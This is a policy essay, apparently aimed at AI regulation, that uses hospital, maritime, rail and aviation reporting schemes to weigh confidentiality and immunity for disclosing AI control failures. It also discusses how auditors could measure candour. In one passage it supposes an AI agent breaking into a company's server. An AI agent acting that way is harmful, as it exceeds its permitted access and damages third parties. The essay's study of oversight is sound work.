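Much of the increase from 14% to 35% probably came from detection that doesn't depend on anyone admitting a mistake, rather than from greater willingness to report. The 2025 figure also counts surveillance systems other than incident reports. Fierce Healthcare reported in *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* that medical record reviews had most often flagged the captured events (54%), followed by real-time patient monitoring (40%).

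Both reviews measured whether the hospital knew about the harm. A companion report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals told the government about few of the harms they knew of. (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare.) Reporting to the government is the step most like an AI company's decision to disclose.

Inspectors could do something similar at an AI developer by reading the logs of a random sample of agent sessions and checking which of the control failures they found were already in the developer's reports. Like chart review, this would find only what people or machines had recorded. The hospital reviews also counted only events that harmed a patient, so their capture rates don't cover near misses.

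### Measuring candor

Candor is harder to measure than the number of reports, and researchers rarely try. Delay is the easiest part to measure. Under the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Notification and reporting of marine casualties and incidents*, commercial ships have 72 hours to send a written accident report, so an auditor could count the late ones. To separate slow detection from slow disclosure, the auditor would need to know when the event happened, when the company learned of it and when it reported it. Public databases may be too imprecise for this. Hassel found dates so irregular that the matching had to allow records up to 14 days apart, more than four times the Norwegian deadline.

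An auditor can also check whether a report is complete. In its 2012 review, the HHS Office of Inspector General obtained the full report forms for 19 of the 40 captured events and compared them with a federal list of useful details. All 19 gave the date, place and type of event, and 16 included a narrative. But only 10 covered contributing factors, which several administrators considered the most useful information, and only 6 addressed whether the event was preventable. Some forms may not have asked for the missing details, and the federal list came out after the events, so the gaps were not necessarily the reporters' fault.

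In HELCOM's data, between 5% and 36% of accidents each year from 2004 to 2011 had no information about the cause. A blank field may mean that the crew didn't know the cause, and a completed one may be wrong.

The best test of candor is whether a report agrees with independent records. The inspector general's office had the charts and some of the reports, but its published analysis counts completed fields without checking them against the charts. The shipping studies match accidents between databases but do not compare what people admitted in each account.

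An AI auditor could list the facts that logs and internal messages establish, then check how many appear in the developer's report. Suppose there are ten facts and four are embarrassing, such as an ignored warning from an engineer. A report that includes five of the six neutral facts and one of the four embarrassing ones is 60% complete overall, but only 25% complete on the facts that test candor. The auditor should therefore score the embarrassing facts separately.

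### Isolating the effect of a legal rule

A study of immunity would need an independent count of failures before and after the rule changed, both for developers that received immunity and for similar ones that didn't. Suppose the share of failures reported rises from 10% to 30% among developers with immunity, and from 10% to 18% among those without it because monitoring tools have improved. The best estimate of immunity's effect is then 12 percentage points, not 20. Comparing organisations that report a lot with those that report little, as some English hospital studies do, can't separate the effect of the rule from the effects of their other differences.

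The reviewers would have to use the same definitions and search methods throughout, and ideally wouldn't know whether a case came from before or after the change. Developers would have to keep the same logs, or a company could raise its capture rate by recording less. The reviewers would also score a sample of reports for candor and count serious failures separately, so that a large number of trivial reports wouldn't be mistaken for success. Counts of accidents that are hard to hide, such as train derailments, can help show whether safety improved, but not whether the reports were honest.

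Such a study would need about 600 independently found failures before the change and 600 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the capture rate from 14%, the rate in the 2012 hospital review, to 20%. Detecting a doubling to 28% would take about 130 in each period. Detecting the smaller rise with a comparison group would take nearly four times as many failures in total.

The small number of AI developers is a bigger obstacle. If one legal department decides how a company reports all its failures, a thousand failures at five companies are closer to five observations than to a thousand. Regulators could learn more from so few companies by introducing immunity at randomly chosen dates, or by covering control failures first at some companies and evaluation surprises first at others. They would also need to change one protection at a time. If confidentiality, immunity and protection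 from lawsuits all began on the same day, even a perfect count of failures couldn't show which protection had worked.

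## Confidential reports in hospitals, shipping and rail

Reporting systems rarely offer confidentiality alone. The railway scheme in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *BOX 7-A Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (2015) also protects staff from discipline, as does Denmark's patient-safety law, so neither is evidence of what confidentiality achieves by itself. Some hospital and shipping schemes come closer to offering only confidentiality, because although they may restrict the use of reports as evidence, they don't waive fines, discipline or lawsuits over the event itself.

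### From the reporter to the published lesson

CHIRP is a British charity that takes safety reports from seafarers, port workers and passengers around the world. CHIRP's *Annual Digest of Reports and Insight Articles* (2026) describes how it handles them. CHIRP refuses anonymous reports because it can't validate them. Staff investigate each report and, if necessary, contact the company, the port or the flag state (the country that registered the ship) without revealing who reported. Once they have enough information, they delete the reporter's details, which disappear from the backups within 63 days.

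Staff then remove the names of people, ports and places and show the case to a board of maritime experts, who look for causes and recommend changes. After checking again for identifying details, CHIRP publishes some cases in a free newsletter.

CHIRP knows the reporter's name at first, so it can ask questions and reject made-up reports. Deleting the name protects the reporter from later leaks, but CHIRP can then no longer get in touch. The reporter has to contact CHIRP to add anything or find out what happened.

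SafeMTS, a US program, collects reports of near misses at sea from shipping companies. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SafeMTS New Participant Welcome Kit* (2024) explains that companies upload records from their own safety systems in whatever format they use. The bureau sorts the records into common categories, removes duplicates, combines and anonymizes the data, and publishes the trends. Federal law stops courts and other agencies from demanding the reports and keeps them out of evidence. Bureau staff who deliberately disclose confidential data face up to five years in prison. According to the bureau's *New SafeMTS Study Highlights AI Innovations to Boost Maritime Safety*, it withholds identifiable data even from the Maritime Administration, which sponsors the program.

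CHIRP can therefore alert a flag state to a dangerous ship while protecting the reporter, but under SafeMTS the bureau can't tell an inspector which company had a near miss unless that company consents. The SafeMTS model would not work for corrected disclosures, because a regulator can't check a repair without knowing which company made it. The regulator could still keep a corrected disclosure confidential from the public.

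### How identity leaks

Acting on a report can expose the reporter even if nobody gives a name. In one CHIRP case, a crew complained of cockroaches in their food and bedding and of a captain who threatened them to keep them quiet. CHIRP contacted the flag state, which contacted the company, and the company arranged a fumigation. Nothing suggests that the captain identified the reporter, but he could tell that somebody on board had probably complained, and there are few people to suspect on a ship with a crew of 20.

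The published story can also reveal who the reporter is. In another CHIRP case, a fairly new deckhand on a brand-new vessel let out five lengths of anchor chain instead of four. The end of the chain shot out of its locker and nearly crushed the deckhand's hand. Anyone who was on board could identify the ship from this, even though a stranger couldn't. Removing the detail about the chain would protect the deckhand better but would remove most of the lesson.

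Some staff expect to be found out. Bany Hamdan, Javison and Alharbi (2023), in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, surveyed 211 staff at a cancer center in Riyadh. They found that 28% worried that someone would track them down even if they left out their details, and 29% weren't confident that the information would stay confidential. Far more, 61%, didn't want to get into trouble. At least 32% of the staff therefore wanted to avoid trouble but didn't say they doubted the promise of confidentiality. A more convincing promise might not be enough for them. (The survey measured attitudes, not how often these people reported.)

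When companies report, the main difficulty is that there are so few of them. Seven companies reported more than 15,000 events to the SafeMTS pilot. The published analysis, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SafeMTS* (2023), uses fewer than half of those events (7,222). The bureau included only years in which several companies had supplied data, partly to make companies harder to identify and partly to cover more of the industry.

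Totals can also reveal a company's figures, particularly when one or two companies dominate the data, as two did in the pilot. Suppose a published table shows a total of 1,000 dropped objects, and company A reported 550 of them, company B 400 and the other companies 50. Company A can subtract its own 550 and conclude that B reported at most 450, which is only 50 too high. This is easier if A knows who else takes part, and the program's sample agreement allows the government to credit participants by name in publicity. A table covering five AI developers would have the same weakness, and the developers know each other's products well.

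### What the 2005 Act protects

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals share reports and analyses of errors with outside bodies called patient safety organizations. For example, when a nurse reports a wrong dose, the hospital collects the report in a system it keeps for this purpose, and the organization looks for patterns across many hospitals and sends back advice. The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes the reports and analyses a hospital prepares for the organization and the hospital's internal deliberations about them.

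This material is privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain it or use it in court. The privilege also applies in state and federal administrative proceedings, including disciplinary ones, and the public can't get the material through freedom-of-information requests. Under one exception, a judge can allow its use in a criminal case after examining it privately and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

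The privilege doesn't cover the patient's chart, bills, discharge records or other original records, and a hospital can't make them privileged by sending copies to a patient safety organization. The patient can still sue over the wrong dose, using the chart and staff testimony. The Act therefore combines confidentiality with use protection but doesn't give regulatory immunity or protection from civil liability. It restricts retaliation against staff who report in good faith, but it doesn't hide the nurse's name from the hospital.

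The Act's detailed rules took effect in January 2009, between the periods that the two federal chart reviews covered. The higher capture rate in the later review isn't enough to credit the Act, because the two reviews counted captured events differently. The Act also applied nationwide, so there were no uncovered American hospitals to serve as a comparison.

### Florida opens the records

In Florida, by contrast, voters reduced confidentiality in November 2004 by passing Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which gave patients access to hospitals' and doctors' records of "adverse medical incidents". The definition includes mistakes that could have caused injury but didn't, and incidents that a hospital's own review committee had examined in private. Patients can also request records of incidents involving other people, although the hospital must protect those patients' identities.

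Florida's change is in principle an excellent test, because it removed confidentiality from records that hospitals had expected to keep private. If confidentiality matters a great deal, Florida's staff should have started reporting less than staff in similar states, or writing vaguer reports. It's unclear whether anyone counted reports before and after the change, so the test has no known result.

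The change would also be hard to date. Florida's legislature passed a law in 2005 that narrowed the amendment, Congress passed the federal Act the same year, and Florida's Supreme Court struck down much of the state law in 2008. In 2017 the court ruled that the federal Act didn't override patients' right to the records that state law required hospitals to keep. A nurse filing a report in 2010 couldn't have been sure whether a patient would read it. Researchers would need a separate chart review for each period.

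### What hospital leaders expected

In *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Weissman and colleagues (2005) surveyed hospital chief executives and chief operating officers about mandatory reporting to the state without confidentiality. Most thought it would encourage lawsuits and discourage staff from reporting errors inside the hospital. Most also expected it to have no effect on patient safety or to harm it.

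The leaders making these predictions have a stake in the outcome, because public reporting could damage their hospitals. They might still be right, since they know how their staff react. But leaders in states that already published reports were more willing than others to have their hospital named. They may have found publicity less harmful than they had feared, or those states may have passed their reporting laws because hospitals there already objected less.

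Only 334 of Indonesia's 2,877 hospitals reported patient safety incidents to a national body in 2019. Dhamanti, Leggat and colleagues interviewed 25 people in hospitals, government and independent agencies for *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia* (2022). Some said that hospitals didn't believe the reports would stay confidential, even though the reports left out the hospital's name. One interviewee wanted a law guaranteeing that reporting was safe for the hospital.

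However, it was mainly the independent agencies that raised confidentiality. The hospitals' own staff talked more about workload and about colleagues who didn't know what to report. Interviewees also complained that hospitals heard nothing back. The interviews can't show how many more hospitals would report if they trusted the promise of confidentiality.

### Confidentiality and reporting in English hospitals

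In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) compared reporting rates in English hospital trusts (organizations that run one or more hospitals) with answers to a national staff survey. They used Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows seven of the nine survey questions.

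| What staff said about their hospital trust | Correlation with reporting rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| It encourages reporting | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| It tells staff about incidents | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| It gives feedback on changes made | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| It treats reports confidentially | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| It takes action to prevent further incidents | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| It treats staff involved in incidents fairly | 0.07 | 0.37 |
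| It punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |

Trusts whose staff thought reports were confidential tended to report more, but only slightly. The rank correlation was 0.17, which means the ranking on confidentiality accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in the ranking on reporting. With about 148 trusts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.3, so the higher correlation for encouragement (0.26) doesn't show that encouragement matters more than confidentiality.

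Testing nine questions also makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by nine, which gives about 0.006. The result for encouragement is still significant at that threshold, but the result for confidentiality isn't. It is also odd that punishment is related to reporting while fair treatment, which is close to its opposite, apparently isn't.

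Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that confidentiality causes reporting. A well-run trust might keep reports private and also give its staff time to write them. Causation could also run the other way, since a trust that receives many reports has more incidents to tell its staff about. The reporting rate also depends on how many errors happen, and Howell and colleagues advise against using the rate to judge a hospital's safety.

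The comparison is even weaker evidence about the effect of a law. All these trusts reported to the same national system, but they differed in whether staff believed their own trust kept reports confidential. That belief may take years to change after a government changes the rules.

### Counting reports at sea and on the railways

CHIRP received 330 maritime reports in 2025. CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) records 300 from individuals in the year to March 2025, a third above the five-year average of 224. Companies also shared 980 internal reports. CHIRP raised 73 maritime cases with companies, regulators or flag states.

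CHIRP reads the increase as a sign that seafarers value the program. That may be right, but nobody knows how many events potential reporters saw, so we can't calculate what share they reported. And 330 reports is a small number for a program that accepts them from ships anywhere in the world. In the same year, reports from commercial flight crew to CHIRP's aviation program fell from 98 to 52, and the charity didn't know whether to be "concerned or reassured". Both programs promise confidentiality, so something else must explain why their numbers moved in opposite directions.

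SafeMTS has far more reports from far fewer sources. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SafeMTS Report* (2025) analyzes 19,161 events that eight companies recorded from 2020 to 2024. In an August 2023 notice, the bureau had planned for 100 responses, submitted quarterly, which implies at least 25 companies. The companies volunteered, and the bureau warns that they don't represent the industry. Counts also aren't comparable between companies, because some include hazards that crew noticed on their rounds and others include only near misses.

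Legal protection seems to have helped the program start. The US Coast Guard, the Maritime Administration and industry tried to set up a similar scheme in the 1990s, but it never started because of legal and confidentiality concerns, including the fear that near-miss reports would lead to enforcement. SafeMTS addressed those concerns, and seven companies handed over thousands of records that they had already collected for their own use. The protection helped move records from companies to the government, but there is no evidence that it led crews to report more near misses to their employers.

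These records vary in candor. In the pilot, the reviewers could find a cause under the program's standard headings for only 5% of events. Language models later extracted at least one cause from the written descriptions of nearly every event, with accuracy in the high 80s, but a model can't recover a cause that the company left out. Some descriptions were frank, and "being lucky" was a common explanation for why a dropped object had injured nobody.

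SafeMTS also mostly collects reports of events that did little or no harm, because US law already requires companies to report marine casualties and other serious incidents to the authorities. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether a company would voluntarily report a serious failure that it could otherwise hide.

Britain's railways have CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System. In *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, transport minister Mather (2025) called it the main independent mechanism for reporting railway safety incidents. Train crew were the largest group of reporters in 2025/26, after a considerable increase in the number raising concerns. Some described local practices that departed from the official rules, such as staff dispatching trains in several different ways. In a survey by CIRAS, 79% of the members who responded agreed that the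 system surfaced concerns their company might otherwise miss. This evidence doesn't show how many reports CIRAS receives or what share of safety problems reach it, and the members' opinion is not an independent check.

### The case against secrecy

Amendment 7 reflects a serious objection to confidential reporting, that the people who most need the information, the injured and the public, don't get it. One of CHIRP's cases concerned a 24-meter vessel that went to sea with passengers despite having expired or broken fire extinguishers, no flares and no life jackets in its cabins. CHIRP published the conditions but not the vessel's name, so a future passenger or deckhand can't tell which vessel to avoid.

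Defenders of confidentiality reply that the underlying facts remain accessible. The 2005 Act leaves the patient's chart available, and a lawyer can question the nurse under oath. This is a good answer when the patient knows something went wrong and the chart shows what. But the federal chart reviews needed nurses, coders and physicians to find the harm, and few patients could do the same with their own charts. The chart may also record an overdose but not that a nurse had complained about the pump a month earlier. If the complaint appears only in the privileged report, the lawyer has to guess that there was one to ask about.

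How much the public loses from secrecy also depends on whether staff would write the reports without it. Suppose a hospital's staff would write 20 reports a year if patients could read them and 50 if they couldn't. With secrecy, patients lose access to 20 reports, and the hospital gets 30 more chances to fix something. If staff would write 50 either way, patients lose access to 50 reports and the hospital gets no extra ones. The English correlations are too weak to show which case is closer to the truth. Data from Florida might have settled the question, but there is no known before-and-after count of reports there.

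A compromise is to keep the candid analysis confidential while telling injured people what happened to them. Hospitals can do this under the 2005 Act because they can explain the event from the patient's chart. It would be harder in AI because the developer usually holds the logs, and a company whose server an agent broke into may be unable to work out what happened without them. The facts would stay available to that company only if the law required the developer to keep the logs and tell the company about the break-in.

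## Immunity from discipline and enforcement

Confidentiality does little for a worker whose manager already knows, or will soon find out, who made the mistake. When crews on one American railroad damaged a switch by driving a train through it while it was set for the other track, they sometimes tried to mend it themselves and told nobody, because they feared discipline. They didn't always mend it properly, and the next train could derail. A promise not to punish them might have helped more than confidentiality, since a manager who learns which switch is damaged can usually work out who drove over it.

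The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) offers this immunity. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates US rail safety, began testing it in 2007. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the first four railroads to take part for about five years each.

### From the close call to the waiver

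An employee who sees or causes a close call writes to a neutral receiver, originally the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and now NASA, which cannot regulate railroads or punish their staff. According to NASA, most current agreements give employees 48 hours or three business days to report if they want a waiver of discipline. Analysts combine reports about the same event, phone the reporter if details are missing, remove identifying information and send the account to a review team at the railroad.

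Managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector sit on the team. They ask repeatedly why the event happened, so that they consider causes such as fatigue, confusing rules or pressure to keep trains moving, as well as the person who made the mistake. The inspector can't discuss the details outside the team. The team then recommends corrective actions, and senior managers decide on those it can't carry out itself. Three of the pilot railroads redesigned the bulletins that told crews about speed restrictions, because crews had found them hard to read. Another fix was to move a dumpster so that the truck emptying it no longer blocked the track.

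For some events, such as a damaged switch, the employee has to tell a manager as well as the neutral receiver. The railroad then knows who was involved but agrees not to discipline them. FRA rules normally require a railroad to withdraw an engineer's certificate for certain violations, so the FRA waives that requirement and doesn't fine the railroad for letting the engineer keep the certificate.

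The railroad therefore also receives some regulatory immunity, which is closer to what AI developers want than a waiver for staff is. But Ranney and colleagues didn't measure whether this immunity made the railroad more open with the FRA.

C3RS is not quite a safe harbor for corrected disclosures, because an engineer's waiver doesn't depend on whether the railroad fixes the problem. This is reasonable, since an engineer can't redesign a track bulletin. The railroad also has no deadline for fixing the problem, and all four pilot railroads had trouble tracking which corrective actions they had carried out and whether those actions had worked.

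### Events that the waiver doesn't cover

The Federal Railroad Administration's *About C3RS* lists the exclusions. The program doesn't accept:

- events that injure someone, or that release hazardous material
- accidents serious enough that the railroad must report them to the FRA, unless its agreement makes an exception
- deliberate damage or deliberate endangerment of others
- crimes, false information and substance abuse
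- events that someone observes and reports to management or an inspector in real time, or that form part of an operational test
- events outside the territory that the agreement covers

Because C3RS excludes events observed in real time, a worker whom an inspector has just caught can't escape punishment by filing a report. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's advice to give little credit for a confession that comes after detection. C3RS also excludes injuries, so it can't show whether immunity would lead people to report failures that have already hurt someone.

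Each railroad negotiates its own agreement with the unions and the FRA, so the details vary. For example, one pilot site accepted reports of minor derailments and another didn't. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that unclear agreements had led employees to report events they believed were eligible, and that they were disciplined when the review team decided otherwise. Employees then sent fewer reports or left out details that might identify them. At one of the original pilots, an employee lost six months of work over an offence related to a report. When the limits of a waiver are unclear, employees who report can end up worse off than those who stay silent.

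### Results at the four pilots

The pilots started between 2007 and 2011 at four railroads: Union Pacific (around North Platte, Nebraska), Canadian Pacific (in the Chicago area), New Jersey Transit, and Amtrak. The organizers looked for railroads where unions and managers already trusted each other enough to negotiate an agreement, so the results may be better than a typical railroad could expect.

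Ranney and colleagues combined interviews and staff surveys with the railroads' own accident records. They referred to the sites by number to keep them anonymous. Only Sites 1 and 4 provided derailment figures for similar or neighboring areas without C3RS.

| Site | Monthly reports per 100 eligible employees | Change in derailments | Change in the comparison area | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
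| 1 | 1.37, later 0.87 | −41% (human error) | +9%, not significant | Discipline hearings down about 90%, according to interviewees |
| 2 | 0.75, later 0.45 | −30% (caused by damaged switches), in months of high use | No comparison area | Injuries down 18% in periods of high use |
| 3 | 0.57, later 0.80 | −20% (all yard derailments), not significant | No comparison area | Discipline hearings down 39% |
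| 4 | 3.10 | −41% (human error), not significant | −39% | No measurable effect on safety |

Derailments from human error fell by 41% at Site 4, the same as at Site 1, but they fell by almost as much in parts of Site 4's region without C3RS, so something else was probably making the whole region safer. The same could be true of Sites 2 and 3, which had no comparison areas. The finding that derailments fell at three sites therefore includes only one result with a control.

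That result is fairly strong. Site 1's rate fell from 4.85 to 2.87 derailments per 100,000 cars moved, still slightly above the comparison area's, which rose from 2.15 to 2.35. If Site 1's rate had risen in the same proportion, it would have reached about 5.3, so the actual rate was 46% lower than expected. But Site 1 started at more than twice the comparison area's rate, and a site with an unusually bad record may improve without any new program.

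The Federal Railroad Administration's earlier *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012), apparently about the same site, reported a similar but weaker result. The number of cars moved between incidents rose 31% after the first corrective actions, an increase that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Two comparison areas had no significant change.

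At Site 2, the evaluators counted a month as "high use" if employees had reported at least one damaged switch to C3RS. They compared 45 such months with about 54 others, most of them before the program began. The published rates imply roughly 25 derailments in the high-use months and 43 in the others. These numbers are small, and the evaluators chose the definition of "high use" after interviewees had told them how the program was preventing derailments. However, the program's years were unusually snowy, and snow tends to cause derailments. The evaluators estimated that the reduction would have been close to 50% with normal snowfall.

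The fall in discipline hearings is weak evidence about safety, because waiving discipline removes hearings by design. Holding fewer hearings did save money. Site 3 held 89 fewer than it would have at its earlier rate, and interviewees estimated that each hearing cost about $10,000. Such savings give managers a reason to keep the program even if they doubt it prevents accidents.

Safety culture improved at all four sites, mainly in how workers rated their supervisors. At Site 3 the railroad ran its own survey, and the evaluators couldn't test whether the change was significant. Workers at Site 4 rated supervisors as fairer by the end, but the program there had no measurable effect on accidents, so these ratings aren't a good substitute for accident data.

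The evaluators also considered whether immunity would make crews careless, as economic theory suggests it could, but found no sign of this in the derailment figures. Even without the threat of discipline, train crews have a strong reason to be careful, since a derailment could kill them. A company that runs an AI system usually faces no such physical danger.

### Many reports with little in them

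In *C3RS is Implementing Corrective Actions and Expanding Within the Railroad Industry* (2016), the Federal Railroad Administration counted 5,162 reports up to June 2015 and treated the flow of reports as evidence that C3RS was working. Site 4 had by far the highest reporting rate at that point, but by the final evaluation it was the only site with no safety benefit.

Some employees at Site 4 used C3RS mainly to avoid discipline, and their reports often lacked the detail that the review team needed to find a cause. Management had meanwhile introduced a harsher discipline system, which might explain why there were many reports but little candor. Harsher discipline makes a waiver more valuable but giving details riskier. The share of surveyed workers willing to report fell from 82% to 62%. The most common reason for unwillingness was that reporting was too much bother (55%), ahead of fear of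 punishment (29%) and doubt that anything would change (23%).

Nobody independently counted close calls at any site, so the evaluators could not tell what share of them workers reported, which makes the trends hard to interpret. At Sites 1 and 2, the share of workers who said they would report rose from about half to 83%, but actual reporting fell by 37% and 40% after the early period. Perhaps there were fewer close calls to report. But Site 1 had started another large safety program at about the time reports fell, and staff changes at the neutral party that received reports may have made workers at Site 2 hesitate.

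There is better evidence that C3RS brought in new information. The evaluators counted 1,630 reports from employees at Sites 1, 2 and 4. In 910 of them (56%), the reporter told only the neutral receiver, and the evaluators believe the railroad wouldn't otherwise have known of these events. In the other 720, the reporter also told the railroad directly.

This split gives a rough idea of what each protection did. Employees who reported only to the neutral receiver had both confidentiality and a possible waiver, so either could have persuaded them. Employees who also told their manager gave up their anonymity, so the waiver is more likely to have persuaded them. Immunity may not have produced all 720 reports, because managers would have discovered some of the events anyway.

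### Immunity and joint problem-solving

The pilots combined confidentiality, immunity, a joint review team and a process for fixing problems together, so the overall results can't isolate the effect of immunity. The evaluators may also have improved the results when they briefed the railroads on which corrective actions seemed to work, information the railroads had lacked.

The timing of the comparison at Site 1 also limits what we can credit to immunity. The evaluators compared derailments before and after the first corrective actions, so the "before" period includes six months when employees already had protection. The 41% reduction is therefore evidence for the program's effect after fixes had begun, and it might have been smaller if managers had collected the reports without acting on them.

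Site 2's injury figures suggest that protection alone wasn't enough to reduce injuries. Injuries averaged 9.29 a month before the program and during a lull of more than a year, and 7.60 while the review team was active. The lull came largely because many of the team's members left at once and their replacements took time to learn the job. Employees could still report during the lull, but the railroad made fewer injury-related fixes.

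The damaged switches at Site 2 are the best evidence for immunity itself. Employees told their managers about the damage, and qualified staff repaired it before another train arrived. The review team also tried to stop crews from running through switches, but its members weren't sure this had worked, because the incidents continued. The benefit seems to have come from the immediate report and repair, which didn't depend on the team's analysis.

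Immunity may be almost enough when the reported problem has an obvious, quick fix. It is less useful for a problem like repeated speeding, where someone first has to work out why crews are missing the signs. Speeding was the most common subject of the cases the teams analyzed, and the evaluators couldn't find a reliable way to measure whether it had declined.

### What happened after the pilots

More railroads have since joined, but the evidence hasn't become much clearer. Multer and colleagues reviewed the program between 2022 and 2024 and found that participating railroads had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently over time. The differences could also have other explanations, such as separate safety programs.

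The number of reports fell by 64% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic reduced train services and experienced staff left. By May 2024 it hadn't returned to its 2018 peak, even though more railroads were taking part.

Review teams continued to complain that reports lacked detail. Some employees didn't trust the promise of confidentiality. At very small railroads, managers could often identify the reporter from the time of day or the type of job. Other employees were in a hurry, didn't know what to include, or were tired by the time they reached the narrative, which came last on the form. NASA phones reporters for missing details but reaches only about 50% to 60% of them.

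Metro-North, a commuter railroad serving New York, partly remedied the problem with confidential interviews. When the railroad already knows about an event, its review team invites the employee to one. Managers stay in the room, but union representatives ask the questions. The manager who runs the program told Multer and colleagues that the team could now develop a full risk analysis from what began as a one-sentence report. Immunity presumably made employees more willing to attend, but the team had to ask follow-up questions to get the details.

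Freight railroads have been harder to persuade. Both freight railroads that piloted C3RS left after the trial. One had concerns about NASA's role and whether a national database would protect its anonymity. The other wanted every crew member to report before any of them received protection, which the national unions opposed. In August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 US railroads were taking part, according to *Federal Railroad Administration* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

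In March 2023, all the largest freight railroads, known as Class I, promised to join. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at one of them, which covered engineers and conductors at three terminals. The railroad extended the trial from the planned 12 months to about 18.

Employees doubted that they would receive the promised confidentiality and protection from discipline. The railroad had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, and review team members thought workers might expect this one to end as quickly. Reporting varied between the three terminals, and many reports lacked detail. Each terminal's review team used its local knowledge to fill some gaps, but the teams shared little with each other. One team replaced outdated terminology at its own terminal but didn't propose the same change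 elsewhere, although it agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem.

The evaluators gathered their information in the first nine months, mainly from review team members and safety managers. They did not measure accidents. The trial suggests that a written waiver doesn't quickly create trust, but it was too short to show whether trust would have grown.

Some railroads object to the waiver itself. *Confidential Reporting* (Mathews, 2025) describes a federal working group that spent nearly two years discussing how to expand C3RS before the FRA disbanded the group in March 2025. By Mathews's account, railroad representatives argued that the program would protect "repeat offenders" but never gave an example of one who had used it to escape legitimate discipline. Mathews leads a passengers' association and supports C3RS, so this is one side's version. The objection has some basis,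 since some employees at Site 4 did use the program mainly to avoid discipline. Railroads can limit how often one person can claim a waiver, and according to NASA some already do.

### Immunity given and withdrawn in aviation

The railway pilot programs never removed the waiver while keeping everything else the same, but aviation came closer. From 1968 to 1971, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promised immunity to people who reported near midair collisions so that it could study them. Reports dropped sharply after the promise ended.

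Near collisions are unlikely to have become so much rarer at the same moment, so pilots had probably become less willing to report them. This is more direct evidence of immunity's effect than anything from C3RS. But part of the drop may have come from the end of the study itself, because pilots report less to a scheme that nobody is promoting. The episode also doesn't show whether the protected reports were more candid.

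The FAA returned to the idea in 1975 with a reporting program that became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the model for C3RS. NASA took over the handling of reports the following year. As with C3RS, a neutral party receives the reports, so pilots don't have to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

AVweb's *NASA Forms* explains that a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can avoid a penalty by reporting it within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. It removes only the penalty, so the FAA can still record the violation. The FAA has a separate program for airlines that disclose their own violations.

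NASA has received more than 2 million aviation reports since 1976. This shows that a regulator can maintain a limited waiver for decades without losing reporters' trust, but not how many of the reports depended on the waiver. *Secret is safe*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, notes that people sometimes report purely out of concern for safety and sometimes to gain immunity.

### Automatic detection

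A waiver gives people more reason to report an error if they expect to be caught. The organizational researcher Michal Tamuz examined this in *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987), after the FAA began using computers to detect aircraft that flew too close together. Pilots then reported more of the kinds of error that the computers could detect, because those who might once have kept quiet now had a good reason to claim the waiver.

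Better detection can increase reporting even when the waiver is unchanged, as the comparison of costs would predict. A study based only on the number of reports might therefore wrongly attribute the whole increase to the waiver.

The additional reports also revealed fewer unknown events than their number suggests, because the FAA's computers could already detect when two aircraft had come too close. The reports could still explain why this had happened, for example because a pilot had misheard an instruction. Errors that the computers couldn't detect were no easier to discover than before.

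Railroads later had a similar experience. Positive train control, a system that automatically enforces speed limits, let railroads detect speeding they would previously have missed. Multer and colleagues found that this created confusion over whether employees could still claim protection, because the agreements treated known and unknown events differently. Railroads and unions had to revise the agreements. An agreement that denied a waiver for everything a machine had recorded would become less useful as monitoring improved, and employees would have less reason to explain the recorded events.

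### Denmark's Patient Safety Act

Denmark applied a similar promise to all its hospitals. Its Patient Safety Act, which took effect in January 2004, requires health workers to report harmful events and near misses, and bars employers, health authorities and courts from punishing them because of a report. A patient can still complain about the same event, and the authorities can act on what they learn from the complaint. The law is therefore closer to use protection than to full regulatory immunity.

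Reports increased for years after the Act took effect. But Denmark had no comparable national reporting system before 2004, so there is no earlier national count for comparison. The Act also introduced the duty to report and the ban on punishment at the same time. A nurse who filed a report in 2005 might have done so because it was safe, because it was compulsory or because the hospital now had a form for it.

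Later growth in reporting is also hard to interpret because in 2010 Denmark extended the system beyond hospitals to settings such as general practice and municipal care, which brought in many new reporters. The Act does show, as European aviation law does, that a country can both require reports and protect the people who make them.

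## Protection from lawsuits in hospitals

An injured patient can sue even if the hospital and the regulator have promised not to punish anyone. In medicine, "disclosure" usually means telling the patient or family about a mistake, while "reporting" means telling the hospital. Fear of lawsuits could discourage both. US states have tried to reduce that fear by keeping apologies out of court, and some hospitals have tried disclosing mistakes without legal protection.

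### Does fear of being sued keep doctors quiet?

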